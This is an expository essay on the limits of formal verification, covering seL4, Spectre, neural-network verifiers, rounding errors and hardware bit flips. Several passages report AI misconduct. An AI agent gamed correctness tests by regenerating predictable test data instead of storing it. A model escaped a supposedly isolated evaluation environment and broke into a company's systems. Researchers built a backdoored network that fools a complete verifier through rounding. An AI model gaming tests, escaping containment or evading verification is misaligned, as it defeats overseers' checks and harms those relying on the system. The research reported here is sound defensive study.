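The seL4 kernel has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that an executable design refines an abstract specification of each operation, and that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C refine the design. The C code therefore does only what the specification allows.

Most of the work went into showing that every operation of the kernel preserves its invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them, including that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap. They also proved that every call to the kernel finishes. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel can never hang or crash.

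The model of the programs that run on top of the kernel is deliberately loose. At any step, such a program may change the memory it has access to in any way, so the theorem covers honest, faulty and hostile programs. Klein and colleagues modelled hardware devices the same way where they could. When a model permits every behaviour, nobody has to predict which one will occur. The risk comes from assuming that something has no effect. The seL4 proof, for instance, assumes that the kernel's operations on the caches don't change its behaviour.

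To avoid having to trust the compiler, the developers later added a tool that proves that the machine code for one particular build of seL4 behaves as the C model predicts. This method, called translation validation, suited seL4 because it doesn't require a proof of the compiler itself. The developers could therefore keep using GCC, an ordinary compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Heiser notes that the C standard is also ambiguous, so a compiler may interpret it differently from how it is interpreted in the proof. Translation validation guards against this too. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this proof for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

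The developers also proved that, under the specification, a suitably configured kernel prevents a program from changing another program's data without permission, taking its resources or learning its secrets. The proof of the last property, confidentiality, was missing for 64-bit Arm processors until 2026, when the company Proofcraft completed it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

Most of the other assumptions remain.

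| Assumption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The compiler is correct | No longer needed on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V |
| The assembly code is correct | Still assumed |
| The start-up code is correct | Still assumed, though the developers once verified an earlier version's design |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Still assumed |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Still assumed, unless somebody verifies the device's driver |
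| The kernel runs on a single processor core | Still required, with a proof for several cores in progress |
| The processor follows its instruction set | Still assumed, though the instruction sets now have formal definitions |
| The model includes every channel that could leak a secret | Known to be false, because it leaves out timing |

A customer also has to check which proofs apply to a given product. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the fullest set of proofs for one 32-bit Arm board, the Sabre Lite. For 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, it lists only the proof that the C code meets its specification.

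### Where seL4 has failed

The developers have tested and used seL4 for more than 15 years, and its record shows which assumptions were risky. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification since 2009. In the same period the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the parts that depend on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. The Foundation has an interest in reporting a good record, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so outsiders could have contradicted its account.

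The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a cache defect that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. A program could ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped, meaning that the processor no longer had a valid address for it. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor would raise a fault in the middle of the kernel's work. The developers had proved that the kernel never crashes, but the proof used a model in which cache operations have no effect on the kernel.

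The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. A published list of assumptions helps both auditors and attackers because it shows which few thousand lines could still contain a fault.

### Spectre

In January 2018 security researchers published Spectre, an attack that steals secrets from processors that follow their instruction sets correctly. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor that has to wait for data predicts which way the program will go and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues from the right place.

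Suppose a program checks that a position i lies inside an array A. If it does, the program reads the value v stored there and uses v to choose which entry of a second array, B, to read next. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid positions, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a position beyond the end of A, where the memory happens to hold a secret byte, say 83. The attacker also arranges for the length of A to be missing from the cache, so that the check takes a long time.
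3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed. It reads 83 and then reads entry 83 of B, which puts a copy of that entry in the cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards everything it read.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 entries of B that a byte could select. Entry 83 arrives much faster than the rest, so the secret is 83.

In the instruction-set model, the third step never happens. A proof that this program never reads beyond the end of A would be valid, and when the program finished, the registers and memory would contain exactly what the model predicts. The secret leaks through how long a later read takes, which the model does not include.

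The developers of seL4 had openly excluded this kind of leak. In its slides, NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where they worked, said that the confidentiality theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". The theorem therefore remained true after Spectre, but a customer told only that seL4 provably keeps secrets would have been misled.

Chlipala concludes that security proofs should record when each visible event happens and should cover hardware and software together. A proof that included timing could rule out Spectre, but timing depends on details that manufacturers often do not publish. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, says his team calculated the longest time that any seL4 operation could take on an older Arm processor, but the analysis became outdated because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. The team has since repeated the analysis for RISC-V processors with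 public designs. It sets an upper limit on how long the kernel can take, but does not show that timing leaks no information.

### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer had argued in 1988 that something like this must always be possible. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from axioms, so it establishes facts about whatever satisfies those axioms.
2. An abstract machine satisfies its axioms by definition, but a computer is a physical object, and running a program on it is a series of physical events.
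3. Only observation can show whether a physical object satisfies the axioms, and observation never makes this certain.
4. Therefore no proof can, by itself, guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a computer.

The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to deny. Spectre illustrates the third premise. Enormous numbers of processors had used speculative execution, over about two decades, before anyone published the attack.

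Fetzer's article angered many people who worked on verification. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal in 1989. They mainly complained that Fetzer had misunderstood the field, which did not promise certainty about physical machines. If so, his conclusion is true, but it refutes a claim that no expert made.

A better reply is that the argument ignores how much doubt remains. The user of a new program has to trust both the program and the processor. A proof replaces trust in the program with trust in its specification, but the user still has to trust the processor. Trust in the program and trust in the processor both rest on observation, as Fetzer insists, but the processor has been observed far more. The program may be a week old and have a single user, whereas millions of people may have run the same processor for years. That evidence is strong for ordinary results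 such as sums, since a wrong sum would soon cause trouble for somebody. It is weak for leaks, because a leak changes no results and users do not notice it.

### The dispute over Viper

The sellers of Viper came close to promising certainty about a physical machine, although the ten signatories thought nobody had promised it. Viper's designers described the chip at four levels, from a specification of its instructions down to individual logic gates. Cohn proved that the second level correctly implements the first, then worked on the link to the third, a diagram of the chip's main blocks. The designers relied mainly on systematic simulation for the link from the blocks to the gates.

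Charter Technologies, a British company that had licensed the Viper chip design, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, claiming that the ministry had misrepresented how much had been proved. Charter went into liquidation before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof of a chip. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed Viper for NASA, found no complete proof that the gates implement the specification. They also found that the specification left out events from outside the chip, and that none of the proofs covered resetting the chip.

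Cohn agreed with Fetzer's main point that people can prove things about a description of a chip but not about the chip itself. Yet the complaint against Viper did not depend on that limit. The missing proofs concerned links between formal descriptions, so engineers could have completed them with enough time and money. The missing events were a fault in the specification. Fetzer's argument would have applied equally to a perfectly verified Viper, so a customer could not have used it to learn what was wrong with this one.

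### Pushing the boundary down

Later projects proved the links Viper lacked. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues joined the verified CakeML compiler to Silver, a simple processor they designed and verified. Their theorem covers a program from its source text to the Verilog description of the circuit that runs it. They ran verified programs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The theorem does not cover the commercial software that turned the Verilog into settings for that chip.

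*Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a verified controller that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network commands. The proof combines the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor into one theorem about the signals that enter and leave the processor. The theorem does not cover the network chip, the bulb or the exact timing of the signals.

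The instruction set does not appear in that final theorem. Chlipala, who took part in the project, had explained earlier that nobody has to trust the description of the instruction set if engineers verify both the software and the processor against it. An error in the description will either block one of the proofs or be shared by the software and the processor, in which case the whole system still does what the theorem states.

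Both systems are small, partly because verification takes so much work. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a system with a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Dividing the system into modules reduces the effort, but only if the modules depend little on one another.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that AI has changed these economics. In five weeks, one person with consumer AI subscriptions directed a group of Claude agents that produced a compiler, a small operating system and a chip design with a RISC-V processor, and formalised a large body of number theory. Hickey sent the chip design to a service that manufactures small designs in shared batches.

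The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. No single theorem covers every step from the application to the silicon, and Hickey states that different tools checked different steps. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to the circuit parts that the system generated. Hickey used SAT solvers for two later steps, to search for an input on which two circuits give different outputs. If a complete search finds no such input, the circuits are equivalent, but the user has to trust the solver.

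In the version submitted on 10 August, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (31.9%) came from anything that Lean had checked. They belonged to arithmetic units and the circuits that feed data into and out of them. AI agents wrote the rest of the circuit directly in Verilog, and on the published layout that part includes the processor core. Hickey later revised the design and gives no comparable percentage for the manufactured version.

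Hickey also writes that no incorrect proof entered the record, but overstates the case in saying that Lean's kernel makes this impossible. While the project was running, from 6 July to 11 August 2026, a bug led the kernel to accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Nothing suggests that Hickey's agents exploited such a bug, and anybody can recheck the public proofs with a corrected kernel.

| System | Lowest layer covered | How the links join | Physical test |
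|---|---|---|---|
| CakeML on Silver | Verilog | One theorem | Ran on an FPGA |
| Light-bulb controller | Processor design | One theorem | Ran on an FPGA |
| Hickey's chip | Network of logic gates | Separate checks by Lean and SAT solvers | None, with delivery expected in May 2027 |

Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so the result does not show what non-specialists could do. But it is good evidence that AI can greatly reduce the labour of building such a stack. If that holds for larger systems, more projects will extend their proofs down to logic gates, and the remaining doubts will be about whether the specification is right and whether the physical hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

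### The gaps that no proof closes

Krentsel and colleagues name these two doubts, neither of which a proof resolves. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the written requirements state. The model gap is the difference between the model of the surroundings and the real world.

They also explain why more proof cannot close the model gap. Closing it would require showing that the model omits nothing that matters. No argument inside the model can show this, because it would have to mention the things the model omits. Engineers can add detail, as they might add timing after Spectre, but the same question then arises about the larger model. They can instead test the system in the real world, but they cannot try every situation, some tests, such as a large power failure, are too dangerous or too expensive, and the world changes after testing ends.

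Both gaps can be closed when people ask for very little. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last 8 bits of the sum. If users care only about the logical output, the requirement fits in one formula and the model contains just 65,536 pairs of inputs. The gaps reopen if users also care about how quickly the adder works, how much power it uses or what it does when it overheats.

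The gaps matter more when an AI system writes the program, because it may try a huge number of designs and keep whichever scores best. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that was asked to speed up a data store. Its program ran six times faster and passed every correctness test. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recreated them on request and never stored them. The written requirements didn't include that a data store must keep what its users put in. The program would also have passed a proof based on the same requirements and model.

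In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating a model's hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The model found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages, got out, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any safety argument that assumed the environment was isolated would have failed, however carefully its other steps had been checked.

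Krentsel and colleagues recommend turning important assumptions into monitors that run alongside the program. A controller whose proof assumes sensor readings between 0 and 1,023 could check each reading and shut the machine down safely if a reading falls outside that range. This catches a broken assumption before it does much harm, but someone must first have identified the assumption. Few chip designers before 2018 would have thought to watch for secrets leaking through instructions that the processor had already discarded.

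## Neural networks proved over real numbers and run with rounding

Engineers can prove a compiler or a kernel correct by reading its code and following its designer's reasoning. A trained neural network consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program has adjusted until the network gives good answers on examples. Nobody chose the individual weights for a reason, so there is no designer's reasoning to follow. But the network is still a fixed calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, and a program called a verifier can prove things about it.

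The usual theorem concerns a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For example, X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y might contain the outputs that rank "stop sign" first. A network that satisfies this theorem is robust around that photograph. The theorem does not show that the network recognises stop signs in general, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of stop signs.

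### Bounds through a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of two neurons. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

Let y be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network gives the right answer whenever y is positive, so the verifier has to prove that y is positive for every allowed input.

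The simplest method, called interval bounds, calculates the smallest and largest possible values at each step of the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output y therefore lies between 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75 and 2 − 0 + 0.25 = 2.25. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the theorem. The lower bound combines h₁ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ to be 1.

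A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Since h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂ in this region,

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + 0.25 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25

Neither input is negative, so y is at least −0.25. This is closer, but still not a proof.

The verifier can finish by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂ + 0.25. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.25. In both cases y is at least 0.25, which proves the theorem.

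| Method | Lower bound on y | Proves that y is positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.75 | No |
| Straight-line bounds | −0.25 | No |
| Straight-line bounds and two cases | 0.25 | Yes |

Splitting gives exact answers, but every neuron whose input might be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers therefore split only where the straight-line bounds fail, which is called branch and bound. They also adjust the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as they can, and process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

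### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The field is growing, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) listed eight teams and 16 main benchmarks.

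The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it. Some allowed a change to a single pixel, and others allowed small changes to all 150,528 input values. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish the models' sizes.

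The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a proof also depends on the network's structure and on the size of the region of inputs it covers. Language models are transformers, a type of network with more complicated operations than ReLU. One benchmark consists of two image transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. Every property to be proved about VGGNet16 concerns only inputs close to a particular image, which is much weaker than anything people would want to know about a chatbot.

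The tools do well on smaller networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. One benchmark contains 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some of the 186 problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

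Networks that are easy to verify are often less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to be provably robust, correctly classifies 83.5% of its test images. The verifier could prove that it stays correct for only 66.0% of them when each colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the two figures fall to 57.7% and 34.6%.

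The competition's "proofs" also give less assurance than a proof in Lean. A tool reports that a property holds, and the judges accept this unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so no kernel checks the reasoning. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch faulty verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check. That would catch errors in a verifier's reasoning, but the theorem would still be about the mathematical model of the network rather than the network as it runs on a computer.

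### Sums that depend on their order

That network usually computes with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Real hardware uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision. It can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but not 16,777,217, which it rounds to 16,777,216. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

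(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. A neuron may add thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor saves time by splitting them into groups, adding up the groups at the same time and then combining the totals. The table shows what happens when the processor adds 16,777,216 and seven 1s.

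| How the processor divides the sum | Result |
|---|---|
| One number after another | 16,777,216 |
| Two groups of four | 16,777,220 |
| Four pairs | 16,777,222 |
| Exact answer | 16,777,223 |

How the numbers are divided into groups depends on the processor model and the software version, and sometimes on how many inputs the processor is handling at once. A company that runs a chatbot usually processes several users' requests together, so the numbers behind one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Some programs also combine the groups in whatever order they finish, which can vary between two runs on the same machine.

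These differences are usually tiny, and they rarely change a result when one answer is well ahead. But a language model chooses its text one word or word fragment at a time. If two candidates have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change the choice, and all the text after it may then differ. This can happen even if the model always takes the highest-scoring candidate.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five standard ways of calculating the same layer of a network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors, and found that the results usually differed slightly. They also found that changing a single input value by less than a millionth made the network's output jump irregularly. No neuron had switched on or off, so the jumps came from rounding.

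The judges of the verification competition face the same problem. An input may narrowly violate a property in a tool's arithmetic but satisfy it on the judges' computer. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a claimed proof only if it works with no tolerance on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle borderline cases, because the judges' software rounds too.

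### Certified networks that misbehave

Jia and Rinard turned these small differences into an attack. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify. This is a complete verifier, meaning one designed to find either a proof or a counterexample for every problem if it has enough time. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken an ordinary picture until the verifier still certifies the network as robust around it, but would no longer do so if the brightness changed by another ten-millionth.
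2. Use the verifier to find the picture within the certified region that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that picture, without leaving the certified region, and keep those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 pictures from each collection with all five ways of calculating the network, making 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a picture that the network classified differently, although the verifier had certified that none existed. They found such pictures in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds most heavily of the five.

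The attack worked only on pictures brought to the edge of what the verifier would certify, so it does not show that certified networks often fail on ordinary pictures. But the certificate was supposed to cover every picture in the region, including any an attacker might choose.

An attacker who also designs the network can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge number. In that order the result is 1. In the order ω + 1 − ω, rounding erases the 1 and the result is 0. The neuron therefore acts as a switch set by rounding. The team arranged for the running network to add the 1 last, while the verifier left the order to its solver, the general-purpose program that does its calculations.

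In tests on 8,500 versions of the network with each of three solvers, MIPVerify always falsely certified that the network gave the same answer for all inputs. Here the running network computed the correct result, and the rounding error was in the verifier.

A weight of 2⁵⁴, about 18 million billion, would make an inspector suspicious, so the team replaced it with a chain of 20 layers whose weights average about 6.5 and multiply to the same number. With ω at 2⁵⁴, the disguised networks fooled the verifier with all three solvers in more than 92% of cases, and with any larger ω they always did. The team also attached the switch to an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes the network's behaviour on a secret signal. The signal was a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner, which is black in every picture in the collection. The extended network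 passed verification just as the original did, but anyone who knew about the pixel could make it behave however they wanted.

This matters if a regulator certifies networks that suppliers submit, because the supplier might choose both the weights and the software that runs them. Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against their own attack. Changing all the weights very slightly before use stops the two huge terms from cancelling, so the switch no longer works. They expected other attacks of this kind to defeat this defence.

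A verifier that handles its own rounding carefully would not have made MIPVerify's mistake. But the supplier can instead exploit rounding in the running network, by making it add ω + 1 − ω. The verifier then correctly proves that the neuron outputs 1 over the real numbers, while the running network outputs 0. Researchers have built classifiers that exploit this difference, behaving as certified in some computing environments but swapping their two answers in another. These classifiers get past every sound verifier their designers know of, because the proof is about real-number arithmetic and the running network rounds, much as the binary-search proof was about integers that never overflow.

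### Allowing for every order of addition

The most direct remedy is to include rounding in the proof. A verifier can protect itself from its own errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes its bounds looser but never wrong. It must then allow for rounding in the running network. For a sum of n floating-point numbers a₁ to aₙ, a standard result limits the error whatever the order of addition:

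error ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single addition, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in the 32-bit format. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the error in the sum is at most 0.006. If the verifier has proved that this sum is at least 0.25 over the real numbers, the computed sum must be positive, whatever the order of the additions. The verifier also has to make a similar allowance for multiplications and carry the errors of each layer into the next.

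The allowance becomes useless if the arithmetic is too coarse. Many AI chips use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which u is 2⁻⁸. If a chip also kept the running total in that format, the limit for the same sum would be about 390, far more than the sum itself. In practice chips usually keep the total in a more precise format, but the verifier has to account for which format that is and for the method of calculation. Winograd convolution, for example, rearranges the whole calculation, so an allowance for plain addition does not cover it. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that every sound verifier come with a statement of which ways of running the network its results apply to. PyRAT, one of the leading tools of 2026, comes close to this, since its developers promise floating-point soundness for ordinary processors but not for graphics processors.

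Verifiers with looser bounds also prove fewer theorems. CROWN, which uses only straight-line bounds, certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original pictures of digits. It certified none of the darkened ones that the complete verifier had wrongly certified, because its bounds were too loose to prove such borderline cases. This looseness protected CROWN from rounding errors only by accident. Jia and Rinard also built a network in which one neuron should always output 0 and the rival score is fixed at 0.0000001. CROWN certified the network, but rounding could lift the neuron's output above the rival score and change the answer. This happened with all five ways of calculating the network.

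Proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999 would also defeat many attacks. But nobody has shown that this margin of 0.00001 is enough, and an attacker who designs the network can enlarge the effect of rounding. Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove rounding errors completely, but it would be slow, and the running network would have to use it too.

### Integer networks and fixed orders

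Whole numbers avoid the problem, because the order in which they are added does not affect the result. This holds even if a sum overflows and wraps round, though every order may then give the same wrong result. Engineers can therefore convert a network's weights and signals to whole numbers (quantisation) and prove that no sum overflows. The verifier and the hardware then calculate exactly the same function.

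Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose every signal is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Each product is then a multiple of s₀s₁, and so is the exact sum. If the floating-point error in the sum is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ restores the exact answer. With s₀ = s₁ = 0.1, every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01. If the error is below 0.005, a computed sum of 0.3437 means the exact sum is 0.34.

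Restricting a network to fewer values usually makes it somewhat less accurate. The 2026 competition included three networks for recognising traffic signs in which nearly all the weights are +1 or −1. The two that also have some ordinary weights recognise more than 95% of German signs. The one with only +1 and −1 recognises 81.5%, though part of that loss may come from its smaller images. Exact arithmetic ensures that a proof applies to the running network, but it doesn't make the network robust. None of the tools proved any of the 45 robustness properties for these three networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

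Engineers can also keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of every sum. They then have to specify the processor, the software version and how the software divides its work. This makes results repeatable, which helps anyone investigating a failure. It usually slows the network down, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each situation. It also doesn't by itself make a proof over the real numbers hold for the network as it runs, since a network that always adds ω + 1 − ω in that order gives the same wrong answer every time. The verifier has to follow the same order, and engineers may have to repeat the proof whenever they replace a chip or update a library.

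Of these remedies, quantisation closes the gap most completely, and allowances for rounding suit networks that already exist. None of them solves the problem of size, because a proof about a model with a trillion parameters is infeasible even over the real numbers.

### A proved monitor around an unproved network

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and prove properties of the system around it. In flight control, this approach is called the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which might be a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the aircraft reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

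Suppose the aircraft must never drop below a certain height. Let v be its rate of descent in metres per second. The simple controller can always slow the descent by at least a metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop it. The monitor looks at the aircraft every t seconds. Between two checks the network may do its worst, which is to speed up the descent by at most b metres per second every second. To be safe until the next check, the aircraft needs a height above the limit of at least

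vt + bt²/2 + (v + bt)²/(2a)

The first two terms are the height the aircraft might lose before the next check, and the last is the height the simple controller would then need. If v is 20, a and b are both 5 and the monitor checks ten times a second, the sum is 2 + 0.025 + 42.025 = 44.05 metres. The monitor hands over control whenever the aircraft has less room than that.

The proof is by induction. If the aircraft has enough room at one check, the simple controller can still save it at the next, whatever the network does in between. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, size or training, or on the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. The monitor's arithmetic also rounds, but it has only a few operations, and an extra centimetre of height is many times larger than the error.

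The proof does need an accurate model of the aircraft. If ice on the wings means the simple controller can slow the descent by only 3 metres per second every second, 44 metres will not be enough. Faulty height readings would also make the monitor fail. Engineers can allow for wind, delays and sensor errors with larger margins, but the monitor will then take over more often, including at times when the network was flying safely and perhaps better than the simple controller would.

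This approach works only if a safe fallback exists and a simple program can recognise danger. An aircraft with enough height can level off, but a car in fast traffic can't always stop safely. A monitor can compare a height with a limit, but it can't check whether a network is right that a scan shows a tumour, because the network is used for that task only because simple programs can't do it.

When a danger is too complicated to express as a formula, a small verified network could monitor a large unverified one. The competition includes two such filters, with about 4,000 parameters each. One is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then has to prove that the filter gives the same answer for every list in a box that contains a sentence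 and its rewordings. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, since a box can contain lists that no sentence produces. The proofs don't cover the language model, which nobody has verified, or any new rewording that falls outside the box.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies proof to the software through which a language model acts, rather than to the model itself, but its guarantee does not cover hardware faults. A monitor in the Simplex architecture can do slightly better. It limits the harm when the network produces bad outputs for any reason, including a bit flip in its weights, as long as the monitor and the simple controller still work.

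## Cosmic rays and other physical faults

The proof of a verified monitor assumes that memory keeps whatever the program last wrote, and that the processor follows its instruction set. Physical faults break both assumptions. Some happen at random, some come from manufacturing defects or wear, and attackers cause others. The cause determines whether a fault happens once or keeps coming back, and whether anybody chooses where it occurs.

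### From the upper atmosphere to a memory cell

A cosmic ray is a fast particle from space, usually a proton. It rarely reaches a computer directly. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, a page from Belgium's solar data centre, describes how energetic particles create neutrons in the upper atmosphere, which then shower down to the ground. A bit flips in five steps:

1. The proton hits the nucleus of a nitrogen or oxygen atom and breaks it up. The pieces hit other nuclei, and the shower spreads as it descends.
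2. Many of the pieces are neutrons. They have no electric charge, so they pass easily through air, roofs and computer cases.
3. Most neutrons pass through the chip too, but occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus and produces charged fragments.
4. A fragment travels a few thousandths of a millimetre and knocks electrons loose on the way. Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a fragment that loses a million electronvolts frees about 280,000 of them.
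5. Electric fields in the chip pull some of these electrons into a memory cell. A cell in a computer's main memory represents a bit with only tens of thousands of electrons, so the extra charge can turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse.

The strike does no lasting damage, and the cell will store the next bit correctly, so engineers call this a soft error. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging can cause the same fault. Particles can also flip bits in the processor's registers and caches, which use different circuits from main memory.

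### Flips per day in a large cluster

Engineers measure fault rates in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For memory they usually give the rate per megabit (Mb), so

errors per day = FIT per Mb × number of Mb × 24 / 1,000,000,000

The best-known field figures come from Google. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) counted memory errors on most of the company's servers between January 2006 and June 2008 and found average rates of 25,000 to 75,000 FIT per Mb, far above those in earlier studies. The table applies the published rates to a cluster of 10,000 servers with four gigabytes of memory each, or about 328 million Mb in all.

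| Where the rate comes from | FIT per Mb | Errors per day in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Google's servers, average | 25,000–75,000 | 200,000–590,000 |
| Earlier studies, mostly in laboratories | 200–5,000 | 1,600–39,000 |
| An earlier field study of 300 machines | Under 1 | Under 8 |

Cosmic rays cannot explain the error rate in the top row, where Google's memory modules averaged nearly 4,000 errors a year each. If these errors had struck at random, nearly every module would have had some, but about nine in ten went a year without one. Among the modules that did have errors, the worst fifth produced over 94% of the total. A module with one error was 13 to 228 times more likely than others to have another in the same month. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most of the errors were probably hard errors, in which a physical defect keeps corrupting the same bits. The monitoring software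 could not reliably tell hard errors from soft ones, and a single bad cell could add thousands to the count.

The same data give a rough upper limit for random flips. Slightly more than 8% of modules had at least one error in a year. Even if random strikes had caused all of these first errors, the rate would have been only about 0.08 per module per year, or about 1.2 FIT per Mb for a one-gigabyte module, which is close to the bottom row of the table. Some flips must have gone uncounted because a program overwrote them before anything read them. Still, the cluster probably had roughly ten random flips a day, and the hundreds of thousands of other errors came from a small number of bad modules.

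A cluster of 100,000 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each has 200 times as much memory. At the same rate, it would have about 2,000 random flips a day, though newer kinds of memory may be more or less sensitive. Error-correcting codes undo most such flips before a program sees them, but each year 1.3% of Google's machines had an error that the code could detect and not correct. Google shut down any machine with such an error and replaced the memory module.

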